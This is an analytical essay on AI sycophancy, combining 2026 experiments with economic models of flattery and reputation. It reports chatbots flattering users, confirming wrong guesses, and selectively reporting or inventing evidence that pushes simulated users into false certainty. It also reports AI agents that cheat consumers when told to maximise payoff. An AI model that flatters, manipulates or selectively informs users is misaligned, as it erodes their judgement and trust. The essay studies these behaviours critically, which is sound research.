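Real users probably learn more slowly than this calculation assumes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each received 30 AI recommendations on grammar, travel and questions about images. After each one they found out whether the AI had been correct, then estimated how likely it was to be correct in future. In 67% of cases the estimate didn't change. On average, people changed their estimates about half as much as a standard statistical benchmark implied. If that applied here, users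 would need roughly 100 outcomes instead of 49. Some people may have learned a little and rounded the change away, but doubts too small to affect a user's choice do an advisor little harm.

### Constant agreement gives a pure flatterer away

A user can often tell a flatterer from an honest advisor without learning any outcomes, because she can see how often the advisor agrees with her. The honest advisor in the running example agrees on 64% of questions, so the probability that it agrees seven times in a row is only 0.64⁷, or about 4%. The flatterer always agrees, so seven agreements in a row favour flattery by about 23 to 1. A single disagreement rules out the pure flatterer, and an honest advisor will usually disagree within the first three questions.

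Even a user who believes she is never wrong should expect an advisor with 85% accuracy to disagree with her on 15% of questions, and should become suspicious after 19 straight agreements. Vanity alone therefore doesn't explain why a user would fail to notice flattery.

One likely explanation is that people read agreement as a sign of good judgement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Counting an advisor's agreements doesn't help someone who takes each one as evidence of good judgement. Users also rarely state a view to an advisor as plainly as in the running example. If they ask for help with a plan and get three suggestions and a compliment, they have no clear agreement or disagreement to count.

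A chatbot user could run a much sharper test by asking opposite questions in separate conversations. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. An honest advisor who has received no new evidence can't agree with both. A client who tried this on her accountant would look odd, but a user can do it undetected with a chatbot that has no memory of the first conversation. However, few people who are happy with an answer have much reason to run the test.

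### Why a partial flatterer is harder to catch

Most flatterers don't agree with everything. Suppose an advisor holds the same honest opinions as before but hides a random half of its disagreements. It then agrees with the user 82% of the time and is right 77.5% of the time. The user would need about 38 questions, rather than seven, to recognise it from its pattern of agreement. She would need to check about 170 outcomes to tell it from an honest advisor by accuracy, which would take about 1,700 pieces of advice if she checks one in ten.

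She would also have to know how much agreement to expect, and that depends on how often she is right. If she is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will expect an honest advisor to agree with her on about 82% of questions. She will then take the partial flatterer to be fully honest and the honest advisor, who agrees on only 64%, to be incompetent or contrary.

An advisor can do even better by choosing which disagreements to hide. If it corrects a user's spelling and dates but never her business plan, she learns very little about the answers that matter most to her by counting how often it agrees with her.

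### How flattery hides the evidence against itself

A flatterer can also make the user's mistakes harder to find. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Suppose she guesses "numbers that go up by two", but the true rule is "even numbers". If an advisor then shows her 8-10-12, it feels like confirmation, even though it fits both rules and so can't show which is right. The sequence 2-8-14 would have shown her that she was wrong.

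In their experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1 or a version of it that followed special instructions. These are the shares of people who found the rule, among the 504 who gave a final answer:

| What the AI did after hearing the guess | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking | 11.8% |
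| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as usual, with no such instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot did no better than those using the one told to confirm guesses, and Batista and Griffiths report that their confidence rose by a comparable amount. The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is reliable. More people dropped out of the random condition than the others, but its success rate would still be about 25% if every dropout counted as a failure. The smaller difference between sequences that didn't fit the guess and those that did could be due to chance.

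The AI that confirmed guesses had instructions to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule. A player who later learned the rule and reread the conversation would find no false example to count against the AI.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why a sensible user is misled by this. In a simple case, many users each state a guess, with more likely guesses coming up more often. An advisor replies to each user with evidence that would be typical if the guess were true. Each user takes the evidence at face value and updates correctly. On average the group's beliefs don't move, because the evidence reflects only their guesses, but each user grows steadily more certain of her own guess. If 70% of them were right at the start, about 70% will be right at the end, and those who are wrong will be much harder to persuade.

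Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, follow such a conversation over 100 rounds. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and begins with no opinion either way. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief in each.
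2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. Some of the time it picks at random and reports truthfully. The rest of the time it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by the laws of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

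Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when the chatbot flattered the user in only 10% of rounds, and it happened to half of users when the chatbot always flattered them.

They then made the chatbot truthful, so it could still choose which of the two pieces of evidence to report but could no longer invent any. False certainty became rarer but didn't go away. Suppose this chatbot flatters in every round. When the user voices the false view, it can find a true fact to support her unless both facts point the other way, so she hears misleading evidence 64% of the time instead of 40%. When she voices the true view, she hears supporting evidence 84% of the time instead of 60%. While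 she is undecided, these biases cancel out and she still moves towards the truth on average. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that the evidence, on average, pushes her further from the truth. Three more misleading facts than accurate ones are enough to take her past that point.

In another version, the user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimates how sycophantic hers is while learning about vaccines. She becomes falsely certain much less often, but the warning doesn't eliminate the risk. When the chatbot can invent evidence, her risk is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only if it flatters her in 10% to 50% of rounds. If it flatters her in more than 50% of rounds, she detects the flattery and stops listening, whereas a chatbot that flatters less often supplies enough real information to keep her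 attention.

When the chatbot tells only the truth but selects which facts to share, even the warned user's risk of being misled keeps rising as flattery increases. Such a chatbot misleads her more often than one that makes things up, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. A ban on false statements can therefore make flattery harder to recognize for a user who is already suspicious.

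The simulated user gets all her information from the chatbot and never sees an outcome, whereas a real person might also ask her doctor. The model therefore can't show how quickly one outside source would correct her, and Chandra and colleagues chose its numbers for plausibility rather than estimating them from real conversations. Still, if even a user who reasons perfectly can't always protect herself by thinking carefully about what the chatbot tells her, real users, who reason less well, need evidence not selected by the chatbot.

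### When users know who cheated them

Getting feedback and knowing who was at fault are still not enough if users don't act on what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a credence-goods market with GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the consumers. Four experts competed for four consumers over 16 rounds. In each round, a consumer had either a small problem or a serious one, and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, while an expensive one solved both. Because experts always diagnosed correctly, a consumer whose problem remained unsolved could be sure that the expert had undertreated her.

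In half of the markets the experts kept the same names throughout, so consumers could remember who had cheated them, while in the other half the names changed every round. Erlei and Meub also varied the goals they gave the experts, and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in which people played the same game.

| Experts | Serious problems undertreated, names changing | Names fixed |
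|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| AI with no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| AI told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| AI told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| AI told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Fixed names made experts with no stated goal slightly more honest and left their consumers better off. Fixed names did not make self-interested experts more honest, and their consumers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, far less than the $160 they earned when names changed. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. The AI consumers mostly looked at prices and kept going back to cheap experts who cheated them.

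Everyone knew the sixteenth round was the last, so by the backward reasoning described earlier, fixed names should have made no difference. Yet the human experts cheated somewhat less when consumers could recognise them. The simulations covered only 15 markets per condition and one AI model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But what the AI experts were told to care about clearly mattered far more than whether consumers could identify them. People who use AI agents to choose advisors should at least check that the agents keep track of who was honest.

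### Why reputations fade

Even when users keep track, outcomes usually reveal an advisor's conduct only imperfectly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that in this situation, an advisor who isn't honest by nature can't keep up a reputation for honesty forever.

In the running example, if a user is 99% sure that her advisor is honest, one wrong answer halves the odds and leaves her 98% sure. The advisor can flatter her now and then with little harm to its reputation, because she will blame bad luck. But an advisor that does this will be wrong slightly more often than an honest one, and as the record grows, she will eventually work out which kind she has. The advisor could prevent this by never flattering her, but once its reputation is good enough, one more wrong answer does too little damage to deter it.

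The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient players, because a reputation can last long enough to provide nearly all the value that a patient advisor cares about and still disappear in the end. Selection benefits because users eventually find out who is honest by nature, but discipline weakens as trust builds up. Finding out can also take a very long time. An advisor who hides only one disagreement in ten is right 83.5% of the time, and a user would need more than 3,500 known outcomes to tell it from an honest one with odds of 20 to 1.

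Cripps and colleagues concluded that reputations can last only if something keeps renewing users' doubts about what kind of advisor they face. AI developers renew these doubts whenever they replace a model. Jones and colleagues, for example, had to use GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. A new model gives its developer a new reason to prove that it is honest, but it also makes much of what users had learned about the old one out of date. A user who needs 490 pieces of advice to judge an advisor may never receive that many from any one model.

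## When disagreeing damages an honest advisor's reputation

Most users never see enough outcomes to judge an advisor by its track record, so they have to judge the advice itself. One sensible test is whether it sounds right. A doctor who blames a sprained ankle on the patient's diet is probably a bad doctor, and the patient can conclude this without checking the diagnosis. But the same test counts against a good advisor who says something surprising and true. Economists have built several models in which an advisor distorts its advice to protect its reputation, even though its users are rational and want only the truth.

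### How a rational user penalises dissent

Suppose the user in the running example doesn't know how good her advisor is. She gives even odds that it is an expert, right 85% of the time, or a novice, right 60% of the time. Either kind reports the answer it reached on its own, and her own view is still right 70% of the time. The expert then agrees with her on 64% of questions and the novice on 54% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Agreement is therefore mild evidence of expertise, and disagreement is mild evidence against it. If she later learns the correct answer, only the advisor's accuracy matters:

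| Chance that the advisor is an expert (50% at first) | Outcome unknown | Advisor proved right | Advisor proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After agreeing | 54% | 59% | 27% |
| After disagreeing | 44% | 59% | 27% |

Feedback can therefore reverse the incentive to agree, but only if the user gets it often. Suppose an advisor doesn't know whether it is an expert and reaches a different answer from the user's. Its answer is right 53% of the time in such cases, so an honest advisor would dissent. Compared with false agreement, dissent leaves its reputation 10 percentage points lower if the user never learns the outcome, and about 2 points higher on average if she always does. Dissent is better for its reputation only if observability (q) is at least 0.84. An advisor that knows it is an expert can be more confident in its dissent, but q must still be at least 0.44 for the same to hold.

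The penalties for disagreeing also add up. After ten agreements in a row and no feedback, the user would think a flatterer 85% likely to be an expert. The user would think a real expert who reported honestly and disagreed at its usual rate only about 55% likely to be one.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) built a theory of news on this reasoning in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Some outlets in their model know the truth and report it. The rest have imperfect information and can slant their reports. Readers judge an outlet's quality from its report and from the truth, if they later learn it. That judgment determines how much they will value the outlet's news in future. The less informed outlets slant towards what readers already expect, because that makes them look well informed. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) point out in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that this could polarise a population whose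 groups start with different expectations, since each group's outlets would cater to it.

The slant shrinks when readers are more likely to learn the truth, and rival outlets can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the user also hears from a second advisor, whom she knows to be honest and right 85% of the time. The first advisor doesn't know what the second will say, but when the first disagrees with the user, the second has a 52% chance of backing it up. If that happens, disagreeing makes the first advisor look better than agreeing would. The expected penalty for dissent falls from 10 points to about 6, so one rival reduces the temptation to flatter but doesn't remove it.

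### When the boss's opinion is the only yardstick

Sometimes a firm needs to pay for good information but never learns the right answer. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions. In the model, as the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains, a worker investigates a question, and working harder makes his estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Since nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, she can reward his effort only by paying him more the closer his estimate is to hers.

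Suppose the boss is right 70% of the time. A worker who investigates is right 85% of the time and matches her opinion on 64% of questions, while one who guesses matches it on 50%. A bonus for matching her opinion therefore encourages workers to investigate. But a worker who finds out what she thinks can match her every time without investigating.

The result depends on pay being tied to the boss's subjective judgement. Prendergast finds that a firm may therefore do best to give up incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both full effort and truthful reports.

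A simpler remedy is for the boss to withhold her opinion until the worker has reported. Users can do the same by asking their question before giving their own view. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses surrounded by yes-men make their opinions plain. It suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly on whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, the model explains why workers conform but not why bosses help them do it.

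Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replies that firms relying on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so yes-men are mainly a problem for governments. That is possible, but bankruptcy is slow and noisy feedback. A firm can survive many bad decisions if its product sells well, and few firms fail for just one reason.

### When learning the outcome isn't enough

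Feedback does not guarantee honesty either. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private information and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator always learns the truth afterwards, compares it with the message, and revises her opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion and, in the basic version of the model, doesn't know how able he is.

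With two possible answers, the expert reports his own reading of the evidence only if neither answer is already more likely to be right than he is on average. The advisor in the running example narrowly meets this condition, because an even mix of experts and novices is right 72.5% of the time and the user's view is right 70% of the time. If her view were right 75% of the time, an advisor whose reading went against it would have only a 47% chance of being right, so it would agree with her to protect its reputation.

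The advisor thinks the user is probably right, so that agreement isn't false in the sense used so far, but the user still loses information. Suppose she asks three such advisors, whose readings are independent, and all three readings go against her. Together, the readings make it 86% likely that she is wrong, yet each advisor, knowing only its own reading, tells her she is right.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and for these Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible except in specially balanced cases. Imagine a surveyor whose inspection suggests that a flat is worth £400,000, when similar flats sell for £300,000. Taking both facts into account, she expects it to sell for £360,000. If her client will judge her by how close her inspection figure comes to the sale price, it is in her interest to claim that the inspection gave £360,000. A client who knows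 this won't take the figure at face value, and the surveyor can't convey everything she found.

Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), found that in such a setting the expert can credibly convey the direction of his information but not its strength. The surveyor could make her client believe "above average" but not "£100,000 above average". *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts.

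The bias can also go the other way. If the surveyor knows how good she is and her client expects her best overall estimate, she has reason to exaggerate how far that estimate is from the usual price, because better surveyors rely more on their own inspections and less on the usual price. Caring about looking competent therefore leads an advisor to say what a competent advisor would be expected to say, which isn't always flattery.

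### When users suspect bias

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) also assumes that the user always learns the truth, but in this model the user worries about the advisor's motives instead of its competence. A good advisor wants exactly what the user wants, while a bad one always pushes the same answer. The advisor receives information that is usually right and sends the user a message. The user acts on it, sees the truth and revises her opinion of the advisor, and then they repeat these steps once.

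Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, policymakers will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other matters. Although she cares only about good policy, she may therefore recommend a policy that she thinks is wrong so that people will listen to her next time.

The same reasoning applies when the user suspects flattery. Suppose she thinks her advisor is equally likely to be the honest one in the running example or a flatterer who always agrees. If it agrees and turns out to be right, the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to 46%, because a flatterer would have agreed for certain. If it agrees and turns out to be wrong, the chance falls to 13%. But if it disagrees, she knows it is honest, even if it was mistaken. An honest advisor can therefore improve its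 reputation by criticising work it thinks is good.

If a flatterer might sometimes disagree, disagreement would no longer prove honesty. But Morris shows that whenever messages carry any information, giving the suspect answer, the one bad advisors favor, lowers an advisor's reputation and giving the other raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be. If good advisors care enough about the future, messages end up carrying no information. The more often good advisors avoid the suspect answer, the worse it looks and the less anyone believes it, until bad advisors have no reason to give it either.

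So a user rewards agreement if she doubts her advisor's competence and disagreement if she doubts its sincerity. Suppose she has both doubts, and thinks it equally likely that her advisor is an expert, a novice or a flatterer. Disagreement then raises her estimate of the chance that it is an expert from 33% to 44%, and agreement lowers it to 29%. If she still considers experts and novices equally likely, disagreement hurts an expert's reputation only when she puts the chance of a flatterer below about 12%. Hedrih's finding that people see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased suggests that many users are less suspicious than that.

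Several changes bring honesty back in Morris's model:

- The decision at hand matters enough, compared with later ones, that the good advisor won't risk a mistake. Reputation therefore does its damage when least is at stake.
- The advisor's information is perfect, so that any wrong answer exposes a bad advisor and a right one need not count against a good advisor.
- The advisor can prove afterwards what information it had.
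- The bad advisor wants the opposite of what the user wants, as in Sobel's model, so that telling the truth carries no stigma.

An advisor that values truth for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest. A user could create the same incentive by promising to pay for accuracy, although Morris notes that policymakers, investors and journal editors rarely make such promises.

Letting users learn about an advisor disciplines the advisor and helps users select good ones, but Morris adds that it may also lead good advisors to lie. Any of these three effects can outweigh the others, so a user can sometimes be worse off for keeping track of her advisor's reputation.

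In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Ely and Välimäki show how this can destroy a market. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom decides whether to hire him. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic does the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he did but not which ones the cars needed.

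Suppose motorists start out 90% sure that the mechanic is good and hire him only while they are more than 50% sure. If the first three cars all need new engines and he replaces them, their confidence falls to 82%, 69% and then 53%. One more engine would end his business, so if he cares enough about future customers, he will do a tune-up on the fourth car even if it needs an engine. The fourth motorist foresees this and doesn't hire him. That means the third engine would already end his business, which gives him the same reason to do a tune-up on the third car, and so on back to the first. A sufficiently patient mechanic ends up with almost no customers, even though he wants to repair their cars properly.

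The mechanic's patience causes the harm here, whereas in the basic argument for honesty patience always helps. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if customers are patient too. A regular customer may accept some risk on today's repair to find out whether she has a mechanic worth keeping. If later motorists could see what each car had needed, a necessary new engine wouldn't hurt an honest mechanic's reputation, because both kinds of mechanic would have fitted it.

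### Advice that nobody can test

An advisor can also protect its reputation by giving advice that will never be tested. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who privately judges how likely a risky plan is to succeed, then recommends either that plan or a safe one. The client always accepts a safe recommendation, and accepts a risky one more often if the expert has a good reputation. Everyone sees whether the risky plan works if the client tries it, but when she takes the safe course, nobody learns anything and the expert's reputation doesn't change.

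With the figures in the table above, success would raise the expert's reputation from 50% to 59%, and failure would cut it to 27%. If he cares only about reputation, he will recommend the risky plan only when he thinks it is at least 72.5% likely to succeed, because below that he expects to lose more than he gains. If his reputation starts at 90%, he has more to lose and less to gain, so the threshold rises to 82.5%. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that experts become more cautious as their reputation grows if a respected expert loses sufficiently more reputation from failure than he gains from success. We should then expect senior experts to propose risky plans less often but succeed more often when they do.

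This caution flatters the user only if she hoped to be told to play safe. A chef who longs to open a restaurant will find such an advisor discouraging, while someone nervous about leaving a dull job will find it agreeable, and neither will find out what she missed.

A bonus for success corrects the bias. In the same example, a bonus worth 14 points of reputation would lower the first expert's threshold from 72.5% to 50%. If the client instead rejected more of his risky recommendations, the expert would not change what he recommends, because a rejected plan neither helps nor harms him. The client would only try fewer plans and learn more slowly how good the expert is.

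An expert can also keep his advice vague. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can either say "do it" or add a condition, such as "do it if this symptom appears". The condition makes the advice more accurate if he is competent, but it also gives the client evidence of whether he is. Suppose the client thinks he has a 50% chance of being competent, and adding the condition would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%. If the decision then proved correct, the client's estimate of his competence would rise to 64%, and if it proved wrong, the estimate would fall to 17%. If the client will rehire him only while that estimate is at least 50%, he is sure to keep the job if he leaves the condition out, but has a 30% chance of losing it if he includes it. He therefore leaves it out if keeping the job is worth more than two-thirds as much to him as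 a correct decision.

The client can get the better advice by promising to rehire the expert whatever happens, or by making it clear that she won't. Either way, his advice no longer affects whether he is rehired, so the threat of dismissal disappears. The basic argument for honesty relies on that threat, which helps when an advisor is tempted to flatter. In this model, however, it makes a well-meaning expert hide what he knows.

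### Choosing between two advisors

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, adding rivals doesn't help if the experts' information is independent and each is rewarded in proportion to how able he seems, even if ability is judged relative to the others. Hörner and Onuchic reach a more hopeful conclusion by having the user, or judge, choose between two speakers. One is an expert who knows the answer, a point on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Both make their claims at the same time, and each wants only to be picked. Before choosing, the judge uses her rough knowledge to rule out claims too far from the truth.

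If her knowledge rules out one claim, she picks the other. If both are plausible, she can't tell which is the quack's. If she then picked each equally often, the quack would have a reason to make claims near the middle of the scale, because she is less likely to be able to rule those out. She can cancel this advantage by leaning towards the more surprising claim. The quack then does equally well with any claim, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

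If her rough knowledge can be off by up to two-thirds of a unit, Hörner and Onuchic's formulas imply that she picks the expert 74% of the time, and no other way of running the contest would do better. Under their rule, she chooses the more surprising of two plausible claims with a probability that rises from 50% near the middle of the scale to 78% at the ends. This doesn't lower her chance of picking the expert, because the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert whenever the rule applies.

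The judge can restore honesty here because she can decide how to treat two speakers who seem equally credible. If each speaker's reward depended directly on how credible he seemed, two equally credible speakers would have to receive the same reward, and the quack would again play safe. The model also assumes that exactly one speaker is better informed and that the judge has some information of her own. It has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and she picks at random.

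Hörner and Onuchic mainly apply their theory to people who compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. In the theory, such comparisons can reward honesty, but only if raters lean towards the less expected answer when they can't decide. The earlier finding that people rate affirming answers more highly suggests that many lean the other way.

Even in the honest equilibrium, a good reputation can make an ignorant speaker more inclined to pander. If the judge initially thinks a speaker is 60% likely to be the expert, but that speaker is the quack, he stays within the middle two-thirds of the scale. A quack who starts with the worse reputation uses the whole scale. A trusted advisor's bluffs are therefore more likely than a stranger's to be close to what the user already expected.

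## Whether users prefer flattery, and for how long

The users in those models want only the truth, and some of their advisors distort it anyway. Real users also enjoy hearing that they are right. The argument for honesty can still hold if they want the truth more than flattery, but experiments on which they want more seem to contradict each other.

### The price of an unwelcome answer

Suppose the user in the running example judges an advisor by how satisfied its answers make her feel. A correct answer is worth V to her if she learns that it was correct, and each agreement is worth a as soon as she hears it. The honest advisor gives her 15 more correct answers per 100 questions than the flatterer, but she notices only a share q of them, so its accuracy earns it an extra 0.15qV per question. The flatterer agrees with her on 36 more questions per 100, which earns it an extra 0.36a per question.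 The honest advisor therefore scores higher only if

qV/a > 0.36/0.15 = 2.4

| Value of a noticed correct answer | Share of outcomes she must notice to prefer the honest advisor |
|---|---|
| 2a | impossible |
| 3a | more than 80% |
| 5a | more than 48% |
| 10a | more than 24% |
| 50a | more than 5% |

A user in the first row notices the flattery but likes it more than being right, so she prefers the flatterer even if she checks every answer.

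The user in the fourth row is more typical of the problem. If she notices one outcome in ten, the honest advisor's extra accuracy feels worth 0.15a per question and the flatterer's extra agreement feels worth 0.36a, so she prefers the flatterer. But correct answers usually help her even when she doesn't notice them. If we count the unnoticed ones too, the extra accuracy is worth 1.5a per question, about four times as much as the extra agreement.

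The threshold also depends on how accurate the honest advisor is. An advisor that is right 95% of the time disagrees with the user on 32% of questions and is 25 points more accurate than she is, which lowers the threshold from 2.4 to about 1.3. One that is right 75% of the time disagrees with her on 40% of questions but is only 5 points more accurate, which raises the threshold to 8. An honest advisor that knows little more than the user will therefore struggle to keep her.

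### Evidence that people favour flattery

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when saying what they want from AI. Several experiments suggest that people don't always reward truthfulness.

The best known is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the research on personal quarrels mentioned earlier. It first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave it as 47%, and its chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%. The chart does the same for a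 second set of posts where the human rate was zero, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The models in the earlier version therefore affirmed users about 86% of the time, rather than the 57% that a relative increase would imply, which is more than twice as often as people did.

The 86% rate covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. A typical model gave about 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so the rate doesn't describe all of its advice.

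The earlier version also describes two experiments on how people react to such replies. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a post about a dispute, taken from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, people rated the sycophantic AI higher:

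| Increase with the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in its competence | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in its morals | 6% | 9% |
| Intention to use it again | 13% | 13% |

In the published version, which added a third experiment, people again trusted and preferred the sycophantic AI. The effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for whether people thought a reply came from an AI or a human, so human flatterers may well have the same advantage.

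However, the second experiment compared flattery with constant criticism rather than with honesty. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes the other chatbot as designed to offer pushback, but that chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever she had done. In the running example, an advisor who always contradicted the user would be right only 30% of the time, so the user would have good reason to prefer the flatterer. The first experiment is fairer, because the critical reply agreed with the forum's verdict, but its participants had nothing at stake.

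Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with gentler alternatives. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that took no side, and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

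Two of their other studies help explain this choice. In one, 228 people rated how much they wanted different kinds of support when seeking advice. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from people close to them than from AI, but wanted information from both about equally. In the other, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more understood and recognised than those who used the neutral one, and got about the same amount of useful information.

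So *a* in the formula can include comfort that people value for its own sake, as well as vanity. Someone who has had a bad day may reasonably want comfort more than a correction. But 45.4% of participants chose one of the less flattering chatbots after only three exchanges with each, so a less agreeable advisor could find plenty of users even if most preferred flattery.

Hall and Hart (2026) reached a similar result in *Does AI encourage lax thinking*. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them") that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. They liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies.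 The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Lee's account is second-hand and comes from a blog that says it writes its articles with AI, so some details may be wrong. Lee also notes that feeling you have learned something isn't the same as making a better decision. Still, if people valued learning above all, we would expect them to have been keener to return to the challenging chatbot.

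### Evidence that people don't want more of it

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested flattery on choices that mostly involved real money. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before most decisions, they then talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or its newer GPT-5.2.

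Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with the extra instructions. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one.

| Change in users' response | From adding sycophancy | From using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
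|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | about +5.5 points |

The penalties for extra flattery are tiny, and the one for reuse could be due to chance. But the sample was large enough that the uncertainty range for reuse runs only from a loss of about 3 points to roughly no change, so a developer who added this much flattery would have little reason to expect more returning users. Switching to the newer model did much more for all three measures. That fits the earlier calculation in which a better-informed advisor can disagree without being worse off, though the two models may also differ in style.

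Talking to the ordinary chatbot also improved people's decisions. On questions with a correct answer, people who talked to it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had no conversation. Across all tasks, it brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push the two groups further apart. A real chatbot can therefore flatter people and still tell them things they didn't know, unlike the flatterer in the running example, who adds nothing to the user's own view. Some users may return for the information despite the flattery.

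Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. A few of the earliest models were slightly less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more flattering chatbot.

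They suggest that companies may have already found the level of flattery that users like best. That would explain a flat trend, but the trend could also be flat because companies keep flattery below that level out of worry about harm or bad publicity. The trend shows what companies supply and is weak evidence of what users would choose.

Naveed and Fain also found no preference for extra flattery, but their results are less encouraging for honest advisors. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and the model's ordinary behaviour. In one study, 200 people each talked with one of the four about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The ordinary persona had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26), though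 its lead over the two sycophantic personas could be due to chance. The objective persona scored 3.76 and 3.73. People also found it less respectful than the others, even though it had been instructed to be respectful.

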